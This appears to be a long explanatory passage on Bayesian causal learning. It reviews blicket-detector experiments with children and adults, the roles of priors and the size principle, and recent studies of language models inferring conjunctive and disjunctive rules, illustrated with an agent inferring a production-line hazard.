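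The drop in B is the most informative result, since nobody had tested B again. If super pencils are rare, one super pencil (A) is a more likely explanation of both trials than two (B and C), so the second trial makes B less likely to be a super pencil. The simpler strategy doesn't predict this drop.

The evidence from children is weaker. Sixteen four-year-olds saw the same kind of trials with blocks, then saw two new blocks, X and Y, light the machine together. They called X and Y blickets more often than B and C, as the Bayesian account predicts. But they called X and Y blickets 87% of the time, even though only two of the twelve earlier blocks had been blickets. An ideal learner would give X and Y each about a 55% chance of being a blicket. The difference between A and B was also too small to be statistically reliable in a group of this size.

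An associative theory could still explain some of these results. If most of the blocks in a box light the machine, a child might associate the lights with that kind of block and so expect the next one to work. Griffiths and colleagues accept that someone could probably extend an associative theory to fit all their data, but they argue that it would need several additions, while the Bayesian account already predicts the effects.

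### Reliable and unreliable machines

Learners can also find out whether a machine is reliable, which affects how much they infer from a single failure. Griffiths and colleagues showed 24 students either a detector that always gave the same result for the same pencil or one that sometimes missed a super pencil. Both groups then saw the one-cause sequence from 2001, in which B fails by itself. The group with the reliable detector rated B at 0.6 out of 10, while the group with the unreliable one rated it at 3.8.

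The difference was even larger among 24 four-year-olds, who called B a blicket 8% of the time with the reliable machine and 79% of the time with the unreliable one. Since the test trials were identical, the children must have used what they had learned about the machine.

But 79% is hard to explain by causal inference alone. In other trials, where B failed by itself once or three times and never appeared with A, the children called B a blicket only about 15% of the time, and the type of machine made no significant difference. Seeing the machine light up with A and B together should add very little evidence that B is a blicket, because A already explains the light. The students understood this, since they gave B a similar rating (4.3) when it had failed once and never appeared with A. The children may have learned that failures were inconclusive and then judged B by association. They also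 didn't reliably distinguish one failure from three, although an ideal learner would with an unreliable machine.

### Learning that two causes must act together

In the experiments so far, one working block is enough to start the machine, and the researchers usually demonstrated this before the test. A learner who assumes that a single cause is also enough to shut down the production line could misread its log. If the line has run safely with dax alone and shut down with dax and fep together, but has never run with fep alone, the log is consistent with two rules: fep causes the shutdown by itself, or the shutdown requires both dax and fep (a conjunctive rule). This learner would overlook the conjunctive rule and conclude that fep alone is the hazard.

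In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (2014), Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues tested whether people can learn the form of a rule from one set of objects and apply it to another. Some participants saw a machine that single objects could start. Others saw a machine that no object started alone but a particular pair started together. Everyone then saw the same trials with new objects: D failed to start the machine three times by itself, E failed once by itself, and D and F together started it twice.

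If one blicket is enough to activate the machine, F is a blicket and D isn't. If it takes two, D and F must both be blickets, and E might be one too because nobody has tried it with another object. In the first experiment, 32 children with an average age of about four and a half called D a blicket 66% of the time after conjunctive training and 19% after disjunctive training. Adults did so 24% and 7% of the time, respectively.

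D had appeared with the lights and E had not, so confused children might have preferred D by association. Lucas and colleagues therefore added a trial in the second experiment in which D, E and F started the machine together, so that the machine came on in half of the trials with D and half of the trials with E. The table shows how often each group called each object a blicket.

| Participants | Training | D | E | F |
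|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 children | Conjunctive | 92% | 68% | 88% |
| 25 children | Disjunctive | 32% | 28% | 80% |
| 24 children | None | 42% | 33% | 75% |
| 28 adults | Conjunctive | 25% | 11% | 71% |
| 28 adults | Disjunctive | 11% | 11% | 82% |

The children treated D and E differently, and training with other objects affected their responses. Association predicts that neither would happen. Most adults continued to treat F as the only cause, even after seeing a machine that needed two objects.

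Adults and children also differed when the researchers asked which objects to use to start the machine. After conjunctive training, 21 of the 25 children chose more than one object, compared with 10 of the 28 adults. None of the children chose more than one after disjunctive training. Adults' possible reluctance to use the word "blicket" for something that works only with another object may therefore not fully explain why they differed from children.

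A more serious concern is that the researchers told participants blickets have "blicketness" inside them, a hint meant to encourage the idea that two blickets together might have enough of it. The hint doesn't explain the differences in the table, because children without training also heard it and called D a blicket much less often, and adults heard it but mostly ignored it. But children might need the hint to learn the conjunctive rule, and Lucas and colleagues didn't test them without it.

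Adults also preferred single causes in a task without machines. In a third experiment, 27 adults received similar conjunctive training and then had to work out which flowers made a toy bear sneeze. None identified flower D as a cause.

Younger learners also do better on other problems, although their advantage doesn't always decline steadily with age. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* reports that younger learners were better at learning unusual causal principles in three kinds of problem. In *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history* (2017), Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues found that preschoolers and adolescents accepted an unusual explanation of people's behavior more readily than six-year-olds or adults.

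Children may have weaker expectations because they have less experience, or they may be more willing to try unlikely ideas. Lucas and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these explanations. The adults' assumption is useful wherever single causes are the norm, and in the first experiment, adults identified F more consistently than children did after disjunctive training.

### What children test when they choose for themselves

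In these experiments, the researchers chose the trials and had only a few possible rules in mind. Picking the right rule from a short list is much easier than working out what the possibilities are. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) instead let 85 four- and five-year-olds experiment with a virtual machine and three objects for as long as the children liked. Two of the objects were blickets. For some children, either blicket alone turned the machine on, while for others it took both.

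The children took about 25 seconds on average to start the machine, but most kept experimenting, for around three minutes in total. They could have kept repeating the first combination that worked if they had only wanted to see the lights. Overall, they were more likely to call an object a blicket if it was one, though they made mistakes.

Before the experiment, some children had seen one machine that needed one blicket and another that needed two. The rest had seen ambiguous demonstrations. Of the children who had seen both kinds of machine, 71% produced enough evidence to identify the blickets and the rule, compared with 32% of the others. Knowing the possible rules made the children's experiments much more informative, so a test that reveals those rules in advance makes the problem easier.

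Kosoy and colleagues compared the children with ideal learners that considered eleven possible rules, seven disjunctive and four conjunctive. The ideal learners needed between 3.5 and 4 tests on average to find the right rule. The children pressed the test button about 12 times and often repeated combinations. By this standard they were inefficient, and many stopped without enough evidence.

But the children also seem to have been testing rules that the ideal learners didn't consider. About two thirds put the same objects on the machine in a different order, and more than one in six tried it with nothing on it. Some repeated a combination as if checking whether the machine was reliable. The researchers inferred these aims from the children's actions without asking them, so some of the repetition may have been play. Order made no difference on this machine, and the extra tests didn't help.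 But the same habit could uncover a hazard that depends on the order of steps, which these ideal learners would miss.

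## How much can a few outcomes teach about a hazard?

A learner can identify a hazard from a few outcomes only if it already considers few rules likely. Two learners can see the same runs, reason equally well and still reach different conclusions because they started with different priors. Bayes' rule gives the size of that difference, and therefore how quickly an agent that infers a hazard should change its mind.

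### Bayes' rule on the production line

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood:

P(rule | outcomes) = P(outcomes | rule) × P(rule) / P(outcomes)

P(rule) is the prior, P(outcomes | rule) is the likelihood, and the result is the posterior. P(outcomes) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all candidate rules. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

Suppose a learner considers ten rules for the production line. Either one of the four modules causes the shutdowns by itself, or one of the six pairs does. The learner knows that the line shuts down in 80% of the runs that meet the true rule's condition, and never in other runs. It runs dax and fep together, and the line shuts down. Only three rules can explain this: dax alone, fep alone, or the two as a pair. All three gave the shutdown an 80% chance, so the result doesn't favor any of them over the others.

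The learner then runs dax by itself and fep by itself, and the line keeps going both times. Under the pair rule, both runs were certain to be clean. If dax alone were the cause, its run had a 20% chance of being clean, and the same goes for fep. Each round of single tests therefore multiplies the odds of the pair rule over either single cause by five.

The learner's final belief depends on its prior. Suppose it thinks single causes are much more common than pairs and gives them 90% of the prior. Each single module then gets 22.5% and each pair about 1.7%, so the odds of the dax and fep pair against "dax alone or fep alone" start at 1 to 27. They rise to 5 to 27 after one round, 25 to 27 after two and 125 to 27 after three. A learner that considers all ten rules equally likely starts from 1 to 2. The table shows how strongly each learner believes in the pair.

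| Evidence so far | Single causes hold 90% of the prior | All ten rules equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Shutdown with dax and fep | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| One round of single tests | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Two rounds | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Three rounds | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Both learners are inferring the hazard, and they give each outcome the same weight. But after one round, the first still attributes the hazard to a single module, so a tester who stopped there might wrongly conclude that it had ignored the evidence.

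The choice of runs matters as well as their number. Further shutdowns with dax and fep together would not change either learner's beliefs, because all three remaining rules predict them equally well. In the agent's original log of six runs, dax ran safely three times without fep (once alone and twice with wug), which almost rules out dax alone as the hazard, but fep ran without dax only once. After these six runs, the learner that expects single causes assigns a 71% probability to fep alone being the hazard and 26% to the pair, while the other learner assigns 83% to the pair.

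Both learners should refuse if an operator asks them to add fep to a line that already has dax, since both expect a shutdown with 80% probability. But on a line with fep and no dax, the first learner expects a shutdown with 57% probability and the second with 13%. These figures are averages of all the rules' predictions, weighted by the rules' posteriors. A Bayesian learner that hasn't settled on one rule acts on this kind of average.

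### Why very fast learning needs a short list of rules

If each run ends in either a shutdown or a clean finish, three runs can produce only eight different records, so a learner that bases its conclusion on the record can reach at most eight different conclusions. In general, *n* yes-or-no outcomes can distinguish at most 2<sup>n</sup> deterministic rules (rules that always give the same result under the same conditions), even if the learner picks each test after seeing the last result.

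Separating ten deterministic rules therefore takes at least four outcomes in the worst case. Four modules, however, can form sixteen combinations, counting the empty line, and if each could be either safe or hazardous, there would be 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible rules. Identifying the right one from outcomes alone takes sixteen. A learner that finds it after three got the other thirteen bits from its prior, either by never considering most of the rules or by treating them as very unlikely.

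A learner gains even less information per run when a hazard is unreliable. If the learner thinks there is an even chance that dax is a hazard by itself, a run with dax alone gives one bit of information when the hazard always strikes. If it strikes 80% of the time, the run gives 0.61 bits on average, because a clean run might be luck.

Gallego's gridworld agents learned quickly by this standard. In Side Effects, where the agent could push a box into a corner, the direct route takes five steps, judging by the scores. One trip therefore gives five warning bits, which can form at most 32 different records, and repeating the trip adds nothing if the warnings are accurate. There are far more than 32 possible rules about which squares, objects and directions are dangerous. An agent that writes a good rule after a trip or two must have started with a short list of candidate rules, and a model that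 knows Sokoban would have one. The agent may still have used the warnings to choose between the last few candidates.

Short lists also have a drawback, because a learner can drop the right rule too early. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, model people as keeping a small set of candidate rules in mind. In their model, a language model proposes and revises the candidates, and Bayes' rule weighs them. They applied it to earlier experiments that showed people members of a number category one at a time. People who saw 30, 31 and 33 first settled on numbers around 30, and largely stuck with that when 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed. When 31 instead came near the end, people settled on multiples of three and disregarded 31.

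A learner that weighed every possible rule would reach the same conclusion in both cases, because multiplying the likelihoods in a different order gives the same product. The model reproduced the order effects because it tracked only 70 candidate rules. When limited to 20, it reproduced the stronger effect found in people who had to memorize other numbers at the same time.

The same thing could happen on the production line. After the first shutdown, the learner that expects single causes gives the pair a probability of only 4%. If it keeps just its two best explanations, it drops the pair before running the single tests. Those tests then count equally against dax and fep, so the learner stays at fifty-fifty however many rounds it runs. It could still detect a problem, because three rounds without a shutdown had less than a 1% chance under either of its rules. That would be a good reason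 to look for rules outside the list.

### What harmful examples can teach by themselves

A learner can sometimes identify a rule without seeing any safe cases. Tenenbaum showed this in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* with a game in which a computer program accepted some of the numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule. Eight people saw one or more accepted numbers, chosen at random, and then rated how likely the program was to accept various other numbers.

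After seeing only 16, people had a vague idea of which other numbers the program would accept. They thought 8 a little more likely than 9, and 17 a little more likely than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that it accepted only powers of two. But those four numbers are also all even and below 80, so logic alone doesn't explain why people were so sure.

Tenenbaum explains this with the size principle. If the program accepts exactly the even numbers, there are 50 of them, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of being the example. If it accepts only powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), each has a 1 in 6 chance. The likelihood of *n* examples is (1/size)<sup>n</sup> for any rule that includes them all, and zero for any other rule. One example favors powers of two over even numbers by about 8 to 1. Four examples favor it by about 4,800 to 1, because four random even numbers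 would rarely all be powers of two.

The principle also predicts that people should stay unsure when ranges of similar size fit the examples. The numbers 16, 23, 19 and 20 fit both the range from 16 to 23, which has eight numbers, and the range from 15 to 24, which has ten. The four examples favor the smaller range by only 2.4 to 1, so many similar ranges remain plausible. People's ratings in this case fell gradually with distance from the examples.

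A learner who judged rules by size alone would choose ones that are too narrow. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" contains only the four numbers seen, and it makes them about five times as likely as "powers of two" does. People don't take such rules seriously because they give them a low prior probability. Tenenbaum's model has 5,050 rules that are ranges of consecutive numbers and 33 that are mathematical properties, such as being prime. The properties together get half of the prior probability, so each one starts out, on average, about 150 times as likely as each range.

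The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version that ignored size accounted for 74%, and one that always picked the smallest matching rule accounted for 47%.

Incident reports resemble the examples in this game, since they usually record harm and leave out the runs where nothing happened. Suppose all sixteen combinations of modules have run equally often, and an agent reads three randomly chosen shutdown reports, all from lines that included both dax and fep. If fep alone were the cause, half of the shutdowns would have happened on lines without dax, so dax would have only a 1 in 8 chance of appearing in all three reports. If the pair were the cause, dax would appear in every report. The three reports therefore favor the pair over fep alone by 8 to 1.

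Now suppose the agent chose those three combinations itself and watched each one shut down. Each shutdown had an 80% chance under both rules, so the results don't favor either. The records are identical, but dax appears in all of them only because the agent put it there. The size principle applies only to examples sampled from the harmful cases, and here the agent chose what to test. If it applied the principle anyway, it would correctly conclude that the pair was the hazard, but only by luck, because it would reach the same conclusion from the same tests if fep alone were the cause.

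Incident reports can mislead in a similar way. If nearly every line in the factory includes dax, nearly every report will mention it, whatever caused the incident.

People take account of who chose the examples, but less than early results suggested. Xu and Tenenbaum showed learners three objects from the same narrow category, each with the same made-up name. Either a teacher picked the examples or the learners picked two of the three themselves. In theory, the teacher's choices should make people apply the name more narrowly, because a teacher who meant a broad category would probably have shown more variety. The original experiment, with 14 adults, found a very large effect of 1.49 on a standard scale where 0.5 counts as medium.

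In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank ran five replications with almost 1,200 recruits. All five results went in the predicted direction, but only two were statistically reliable. Combined with the original experiments, they gave an effect size of 0.53. So people may not fully account for how evidence was selected, even when they can see that they chose it themselves.

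### Finding out whether a module matters at all

The ten-rule example assumed that nothing except the hazard shuts the line down, and that the learner knows how often the hazard strikes. A learner usually knows neither. The line might have other faults, and an engineer may only want to know whether fep makes any difference.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, separate this into two questions: whether a causal link exists, and how strong it is. They compare two hypotheses. In the first, only background causes produce the effect, with an unknown probability *w*<sub>0</sub>. In the second, the candidate cause can also produce it, with an unknown probability *w*<sub>1</sub>. The two act independently, so when both are present the probability of the effect is

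1 − (1 − *w*<sub>0</sub>)(1 − *w*<sub>1</sub>)

Causal support is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data if there is a causal link divided by their probability if there isn't. Since the causal strengths are unknown, Griffiths and Tenenbaum average over all possible values, treating them as equally likely in advance.

Suppose the learner compares runs with and without fep, dax stays on the line throughout, and the line never shuts down without fep. By this method, one run of each kind, with a shutdown when fep is connected, favors a link by only 2 to 1. Five runs of each kind, with four shutdowns, favor it by about 15 to 1, and ten of each, with eight shutdowns, by about 530 to 1. The shutdown rate with fep is 80% in both of the last two cases, so a measure of the link's strength would be the same, but the evidence that fep matters is about 35 times as strong with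 ten runs of each kind as with five.

Evidence that a module is harmless builds up more slowly. If the line keeps going in every run, with and without fep, then *n* runs with fep favor "no link" by *n* + 1 to 1. Eight clean runs give only 9 to 1, because a weak link would often produce no shutdowns in eight runs. If the line already shuts down every time without fep, adding fep can't make it shut down more often, so the runs provide almost no evidence about whether fep is a hazard.

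Griffiths and Tenenbaum found that people's judgments reflect this. In an earlier experiment by Marc Buehner and Patricia Cheng, people judged whether a treatment caused an effect that was equally common with and without it. Their ratings were lowest when the effect never occurred and rose as it became more common. Causal support predicts this rise, because when the effect is already common there are fewer cases in which the treatment could be seen to work. The usual measures of causal strength don't predict it. Across the whole experiment, causal support correlated with ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.89 and 0.88 for the two leading measures of strength.

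Causal support in this form doesn't fit the production line's actual rule well, though, because it assumes that causes act independently. If dax is present in half of the runs with fep, the line shuts down in about 40% of all runs with fep. The method would correctly find that fep matters but treat it as a fairly weak hazard by itself, and it couldn't represent that fep is harmless without dax. Griffiths and Tenenbaum accept that other forms may suit other mechanisms.

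Treating every strength as equally likely in advance is also a strong assumption. Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning*, argue that people expect causes to be few and strong, even in unfamiliar settings. Their prior for causes that produce an effect is proportional to

e<sup>−α*w*<sub>0</sub> − α(1 − *w*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> + e<sup>−α(1 − *w*<sub>0</sub>) − α*w*<sub>1</sub></sup>

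This distribution has two peaks, one where the candidate always produces the effect and the background never does, and one where the reverse is true. The parameter α sets how strong the preference for these peaks is, and when α is zero, all strengths are equally likely. When α is 5, either peak is about 74 times as probable as the case where both causes have a strength of one half.

This prior predicts that people will judge a cause that prevents an effect to be stronger than one that produces it, even when the evidence is symmetric. A prior that treats all strengths alike predicts no difference. Suppose a gene is active in 12 of 16 DNA samples without a protein and in all 16 with it. The protein may have activated every sample that would otherwise have been inactive, but the background is already a strong cause, so the prior lowers the protein's estimated strength. In the reverse case, the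 gene is active in 4 of 16 samples without the protein and in none with it. The protein is the only candidate for preventing activity, so the prior lowers its estimated strength less. Lu and colleagues tested cases like these on 74 students, who judged the preventive causes to be stronger overall.

A learner with this prior would quickly spot a module that nearly always shuts the line down, but would be slower to accept that a module adds a few extra shutdowns to a line that already fails often, since background causes explain most of those shutdowns. Lu and colleagues defend the prior partly by arguing that people have limited mental capacity and learn strong causes more easily, and they allow that the world may contain many weak ones. The prior's influence fades as data accumulate, so it does the most harm when the learner has seen only a few outcomes.

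### Learning what kind of rule to expect

Priors can come from experience. A learner that has worked on several production lines may have found that their shutdowns usually involve two modules, and this overhypothesis changes how it interprets outcomes on the next line.

Suppose every line in a factory follows the same kind of rule, either always single causes or always pairs, although the modules differ between lines. The learner starts out 90% sure that the factory has single causes. On each of two earlier lines, it saw two modules cause a shutdown together and then pass two rounds of single tests. The evidence from each line multiplies the odds of "pairs" by 8.3, so the learner is 89% sure of a pair before it tests the third line. After a joint shutdown and one round of single tests there, it is 93% sure. A learner that hadn't seen the earlier lines would be only 16% sure of a pair on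 the same evidence from the third.

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, work out the mathematics for Goodman's bags of black and white marbles. Each bag has its own proportion of black marbles, but all the bags share two parameters, α and β. β is the average share of each color, and α controls how mixed the bags are. A small α means that most bags are nearly all one color. The learner uses all the bags to estimate α and β together with the contents of each bag.

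When the colors are equally common overall and the learner draws one black marble from a new bag, the expected share of black marbles in that bag is

(0.5α + 1) / (α + 1)

If α is 1, this is 0.75. A model that could not learn about bags in general gave that answer because it kept α at its starting value of 1. The full model first saw twenty bags, each entirely black or entirely white, and learned that α was very small. It gave 0.99, which corresponds to an α of about 0.02.

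The best evidence for an overhypothesis differs from the best evidence about a single case. Kemp and colleagues gave the model 64 marbles, spread over different numbers of bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, its estimates for those bags were precise, but its estimate for bags in general remained uncertain. It learned the most about how mixed a bag tends to be from two marbles from each of 32 bags. It learned nothing about this from one marble from each of 64 bags, because a single marble can't show whether a bag is mixed. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants an agent to learn that modules tend to clash in pairs should show it a few informative runs on each of many lines, not hundreds of runs on one.

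*Learning to Learn Causal Models* (Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2010) extends the approach to causes. Its model uses experience of several causal systems to learn later ones faster. The children in the blicket experiments did something similar when they learned that a machine needed two blocks.

### What a run of safe outcomes proves

Learning is much slower when the harm is rare. In the ten-rule example, one round of clean single tests multiplied the odds of the pair by five because the hazard struck 80% of the time. If it struck 1% of the time, the learner would wait 100 joint runs on average for the first shutdown, then need about 160 rounds of single tests for the same factor of five. It would need about 480 rounds, instead of three, to reach the same 82% belief.

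Safe runs can put an upper limit on how often a hazard occurs. If a combination shuts the line down with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. This falls below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 30 clean runs, a tester can rule out a shutdown rate above about 10% with 95% confidence. After 300 the limit is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. On a line that runs 100 times a day, even a 1% rate would cause an average of one shutdown a day.

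The probability that the true rate is below 3/*n* depends on the learner's prior, so the bound alone doesn't make it 95%. A learner that initially considers every rate equally likely would reach nearly the same limit, but one with good reason to think that most modules are harmless could be confident of a much lower rate after the same runs.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and that future runs will be like past ones. Three thousand harmless runs combining dax with wug do not bound the risk of combining dax with fep. An agent with a long safety record may never have tried the harmful combination.

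### Can a Bayesian model explain anything?

If researchers can choose the prior after seeing how a learner behaved, Bayes' rule can fit almost any answer. After one round, an answer of 16% for the pair fits a strong expectation of single causes, 71% fits a flat prior, and 50% fits a prior that put the odds of the pair at 1 to 5 before the single tests. An agent that ignored the log and always answered 50% would therefore also look perfectly Bayesian.

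Kemp and colleagues (2007) acknowledge this objection and reply that a learner can acquire its prior from data, so researchers need not specify it in advance. This helps explain where priors come from, but their model still needs a prior one level up. They report that the exact setting of this higher-level prior makes little difference to their general results, though another modeler could make other choices. For a language model, researchers would also have to know what it had learned in pretraining about the kind of hazard in question.

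A better reply is to measure the prior separately, for example by asking the agent for predictions before it sees any outcomes, and then hold it fixed. Griffiths and colleagues came close to this with their "super" pencils, since they set the prior themselves and checked it with ratings before the test trials. Tenenbaum's number game is less convincing here. He based the kinds of rule in his model on people's separate judgments of how similar the digits are, but he treated the share of the prior given to mathematical properties as a free parameter.

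Changes in belief are also harder to attribute to an unusual prior than a single answer is. In the ten-rule example, each round of single tests must multiply the odds of the pair by five under any prior that gives some probability to the pair and to at least one of the single causes. An agent whose belief in the pair stays at 50% does not meet this requirement. If another agent goes from 20% after one round to 33% after two, its odds have only doubled, from 1:4 to 1:2, and no prior over the ten rules can produce that.

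But a different likelihood can. If the agent believes that the hazard strikes only half the time, a clean run is weaker evidence and the odds should double. So a tester has to establish which rules the agent expects and how often it thinks the hazard strikes before concluding that the agent gave the evidence too little weight.

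## Can language models work out an unfamiliar causal rule?

The best recent language models can work out an unfamiliar causal rule by running their own experiments. In early 2025, models usually found disjunctive ("or") rules but often missed conjunctive ("and") rules, even when only an "and" rule fit the evidence. GPT-5 later found "and" rules more often than adults did, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a set of games with undisclosed rules. The models received different amounts of information about the possible rules in advance, which made some of the tests easier than others.

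According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Kosoy and others found in 2022 that the early language models GPT-3 and PaLM could not reason about causal structure from observations alone. A year later, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik argued that language models pass on causal knowledge that people have already discovered but do not discover any themselves.

### The bias toward "or" rules

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the blicket test into a text game. An agent put objects on a machine or took them off, one at a time, and saw whether a light came on. Two of the four or eight objects were blickets. After at most 32 steps, the agent had to identify the blickets, with the full record of its tests in the prompt.

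The researchers told the agents that blickets turn the machine on "following some hidden rule", but never named the two possible rules. In some versions of the prompt, they added that blickets have "blicketness" inside them, the same hint that Lucas and colleagues gave to children.

GX-Chen and colleagues compared the agents with an ideal explorer, a program that always takes the step with the highest expected information gain. Information gain is how much a test reduces uncertainty about the rule, measured in bits. If an agent considers the ten rules for the production line equally likely and knows that the hazard always strikes, testing dax alone gives 0.47 bits on average, because only one rule predicts a shutdown. Testing dax and fep gives 0.88 bits, because three rules predict a shutdown, and testing dax, fep and wug gives 0.97 bits, because six do. If shutdowns carry no penalty, the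 best first test therefore connects three modules, and an agent that starts with a single module learns about half as much on average.

With eight objects, the ideal explorer had 512 candidates to consider, one for each set of blickets under each rule. It always found the right one, and it needed about as many steps for "and" rules as for "or" rules. The six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse with eight objects than with four, and generally worse with "and" rules than with "or" rules.

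Poor exploration was part of the problem. Agents that gained more information gave better answers (rank correlation 0.76), while those that took more steps gave slightly worse ones (−0.35). Some models, including DeepSeek-R1, sometimes explored less efficiently than an agent acting at random.

When GX-Chen and colleagues gave four of the models the ideal explorer's record, all four got better at "and" rules, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did worse with "and" rules than with "or" rules. An unusual prior can't explain the remaining errors, because the ideal record is impossible under every "or" rule. A learner that trusts the machine and gives the true rule any prior probability should end up certain of it.

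The published transcripts include two kinds of mistake. In one, GPT-4o wrongly wrote that an object had turned the light on by itself. In the other, DeepSeek-R1 put seven objects on the machine one after another, saw the light come on with the last, and concluded that only the last was a blicket, although the machine had also needed one of the objects already on it.

In a text version of the experiment by Lucas and colleagues, most models behaved more like the adults than the children. They kept favoring single causes even after seeing a machine that needed two objects. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up this bias from text written by adults, but they didn't test this. Any learner that prefers simple explanations might behave similarly.

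The researchers reduced the bias by having the model write 16 to 96 different candidate rules as short programs before it explored. All the candidates were treated as equally likely. The model then chose steps that would rule out as many as possible, and a computer checked every candidate against the results. With enough candidates, the agent did as well with "and" rules as with "or" rules. So the model could think of "and" rules, but without a list it tended not to keep considering them. The method doesn't show that the model could eliminate candidates by itself, since ordinary code did much of the elimination.

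Some blicket tests can't detect this bias. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), a set of multiple-choice tasks for small models, includes a blicket question about indirect evidence but none that contrasts "and" with "or".

### Naming the rules in advance

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (April 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 much more information than GX-Chen and colleagues gave their models, telling it that the rule was either conjunctive or disjunctive. Sonnet 4.5 had to name both the rule and the blickets, and it got every standard puzzle right. It is also newer than the models GX-Chen and colleagues tested, so it isn't clear how much the extra information helped.

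The researchers then used three kinds of rule that the prompt did not mention. In the main kind, objects A and B together activated the machine at first. After a set number of activations (three in most runs), the rule changed without notice, for example to one where C alone activated the machine.

Some agents answered before they could have noticed the rule change. Agents that stopped after two activations were always right because the first rule still held, while those that stopped right after the third were always wrong because that activation had triggered the change. Both groups had drawn the correct conclusion from what they had seen, so the researchers calculated a separate score for episodes in which the agent activated the machine again after the change.

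In the hardest version, the new rule required three of the five objects together. The plain agent found it in 22 of the 30 episodes that counted (73%). A second agent had a checklist for testing single objects, then combinations, then reviewing its ideas and verifying the answer. It found the rule in 31 of 33 counted episodes (94%), but its overall score was only 68%, slightly below the plain agent's 70%. The checklist made the agent explore enough to trigger the switch more often, which ended 14 of its 50 episodes.

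The separate score also has a weakness. Because it counts activations, it would leave out an agent that saw A and B stop working but gave up before finding anything else that worked, even though that agent failed to learn from contrary evidence.

The researchers also added monitors, which raised the overall score to 90%. One monitor used a second model to check whether the agent had found "a rule that worked consistently for several trials but then stopped working". If so, it told the agent that the rule seemed to have changed. This kept agents from stopping too early, but it also gave them the idea they were supposed to come up with. The agent without monitors is therefore better evidence of what the model can do. When the new rule was a single object, that agent was right in 79 of the 81 episodes that counted. In all eight of its failures on the three-object rule, it named all five objects,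 so it had noticed the change but hadn't narrowed down the cause.

In a second condition, A and B worked only in the right order. With four objects, the plain agent succeeded in 20% of episodes and the agent with monitors in 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Success was at ceiling in an earlier run with five objects, so the number of objects can't explain why the later run was hard.

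The last condition most resembles the production line, because the right objects activated the machine only 70% of the time. Each of the three agents was correct in 73% to 77% of episodes. They often inferred that the machine might be unreliable, but still couldn't distinguish a blicket that had failed from an object that never worked. Repeating tests would have helped, since a working pair fails three times in a row less than 3% of the time.

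### Comparing models with adults

Models may have read about blickets, so *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (June 2026) used a "nexiom" machine instead. Two of the four objects were nexioms. The researchers recruited 306 adults online, and 102 of them tested whatever combinations they liked before naming the nexioms and the rule. They didn't learn that the rule was either "and" or "or" until they had finished testing. The paper doesn't include the models' prompts, so the models may have known this from the start.

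The table shows how often each learner got both the nexioms and the rule right.

| Learner | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
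| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Every model did worse with the "and" rule, but GPT-5 did much better than the average adult. It was also about as efficient, averaging 10.4 tests on the "and" puzzles it solved, compared with 11.2 for adults who solved one. The researchers nevertheless conclude that models lag behind the "top human" group. They selected six people per rule for that group because of their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten it on accuracy.

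GPT-5's lead is less certain than it would be if the 24 trials for each rule had been 24 different puzzles. They were six puzzles, each run four times, with the model set to give its most likely response each time.

The other adults took part in two experiments on whether choosing the tests matters. In one group of 102, each person watched the tests and results of someone who had explored freely. With the "and" rule, 45% of this group identified the nexioms, compared with 69% of those who chose their own tests. Both groups saw the same outcomes, so people learn more from tests they choose themselves.

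The remaining 102 proposed their own tests but saw the results of another person's tests. Only 12% identified the nexioms under the "and" rule, compared with the 6% expected from guessing among the sixteen possible sets. The researchers conclude that people need to see the results of their own tests. But this group may also have done worse than the observers because the mismatched results confused them.

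The paper also states that models don't consistently gain from choosing their own tests, but it had no yoked condition for models. The closest evidence comes from GX-Chen and colleagues, whose models did better with "and" rules when given the ideal explorer's record than when given GPT-4o's. The quality of the evidence therefore mattered for those models, whoever chose the tests.

### Testing a guess by trying to break it

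Agents can waste tests by looking only for results that fit their current guess. Psychologists call this confirmation bias and often study it with a number game that Peter Wason published in 1960. He told people that 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule and let them ask about other triples. Many people guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the true rule that the numbers must increase.

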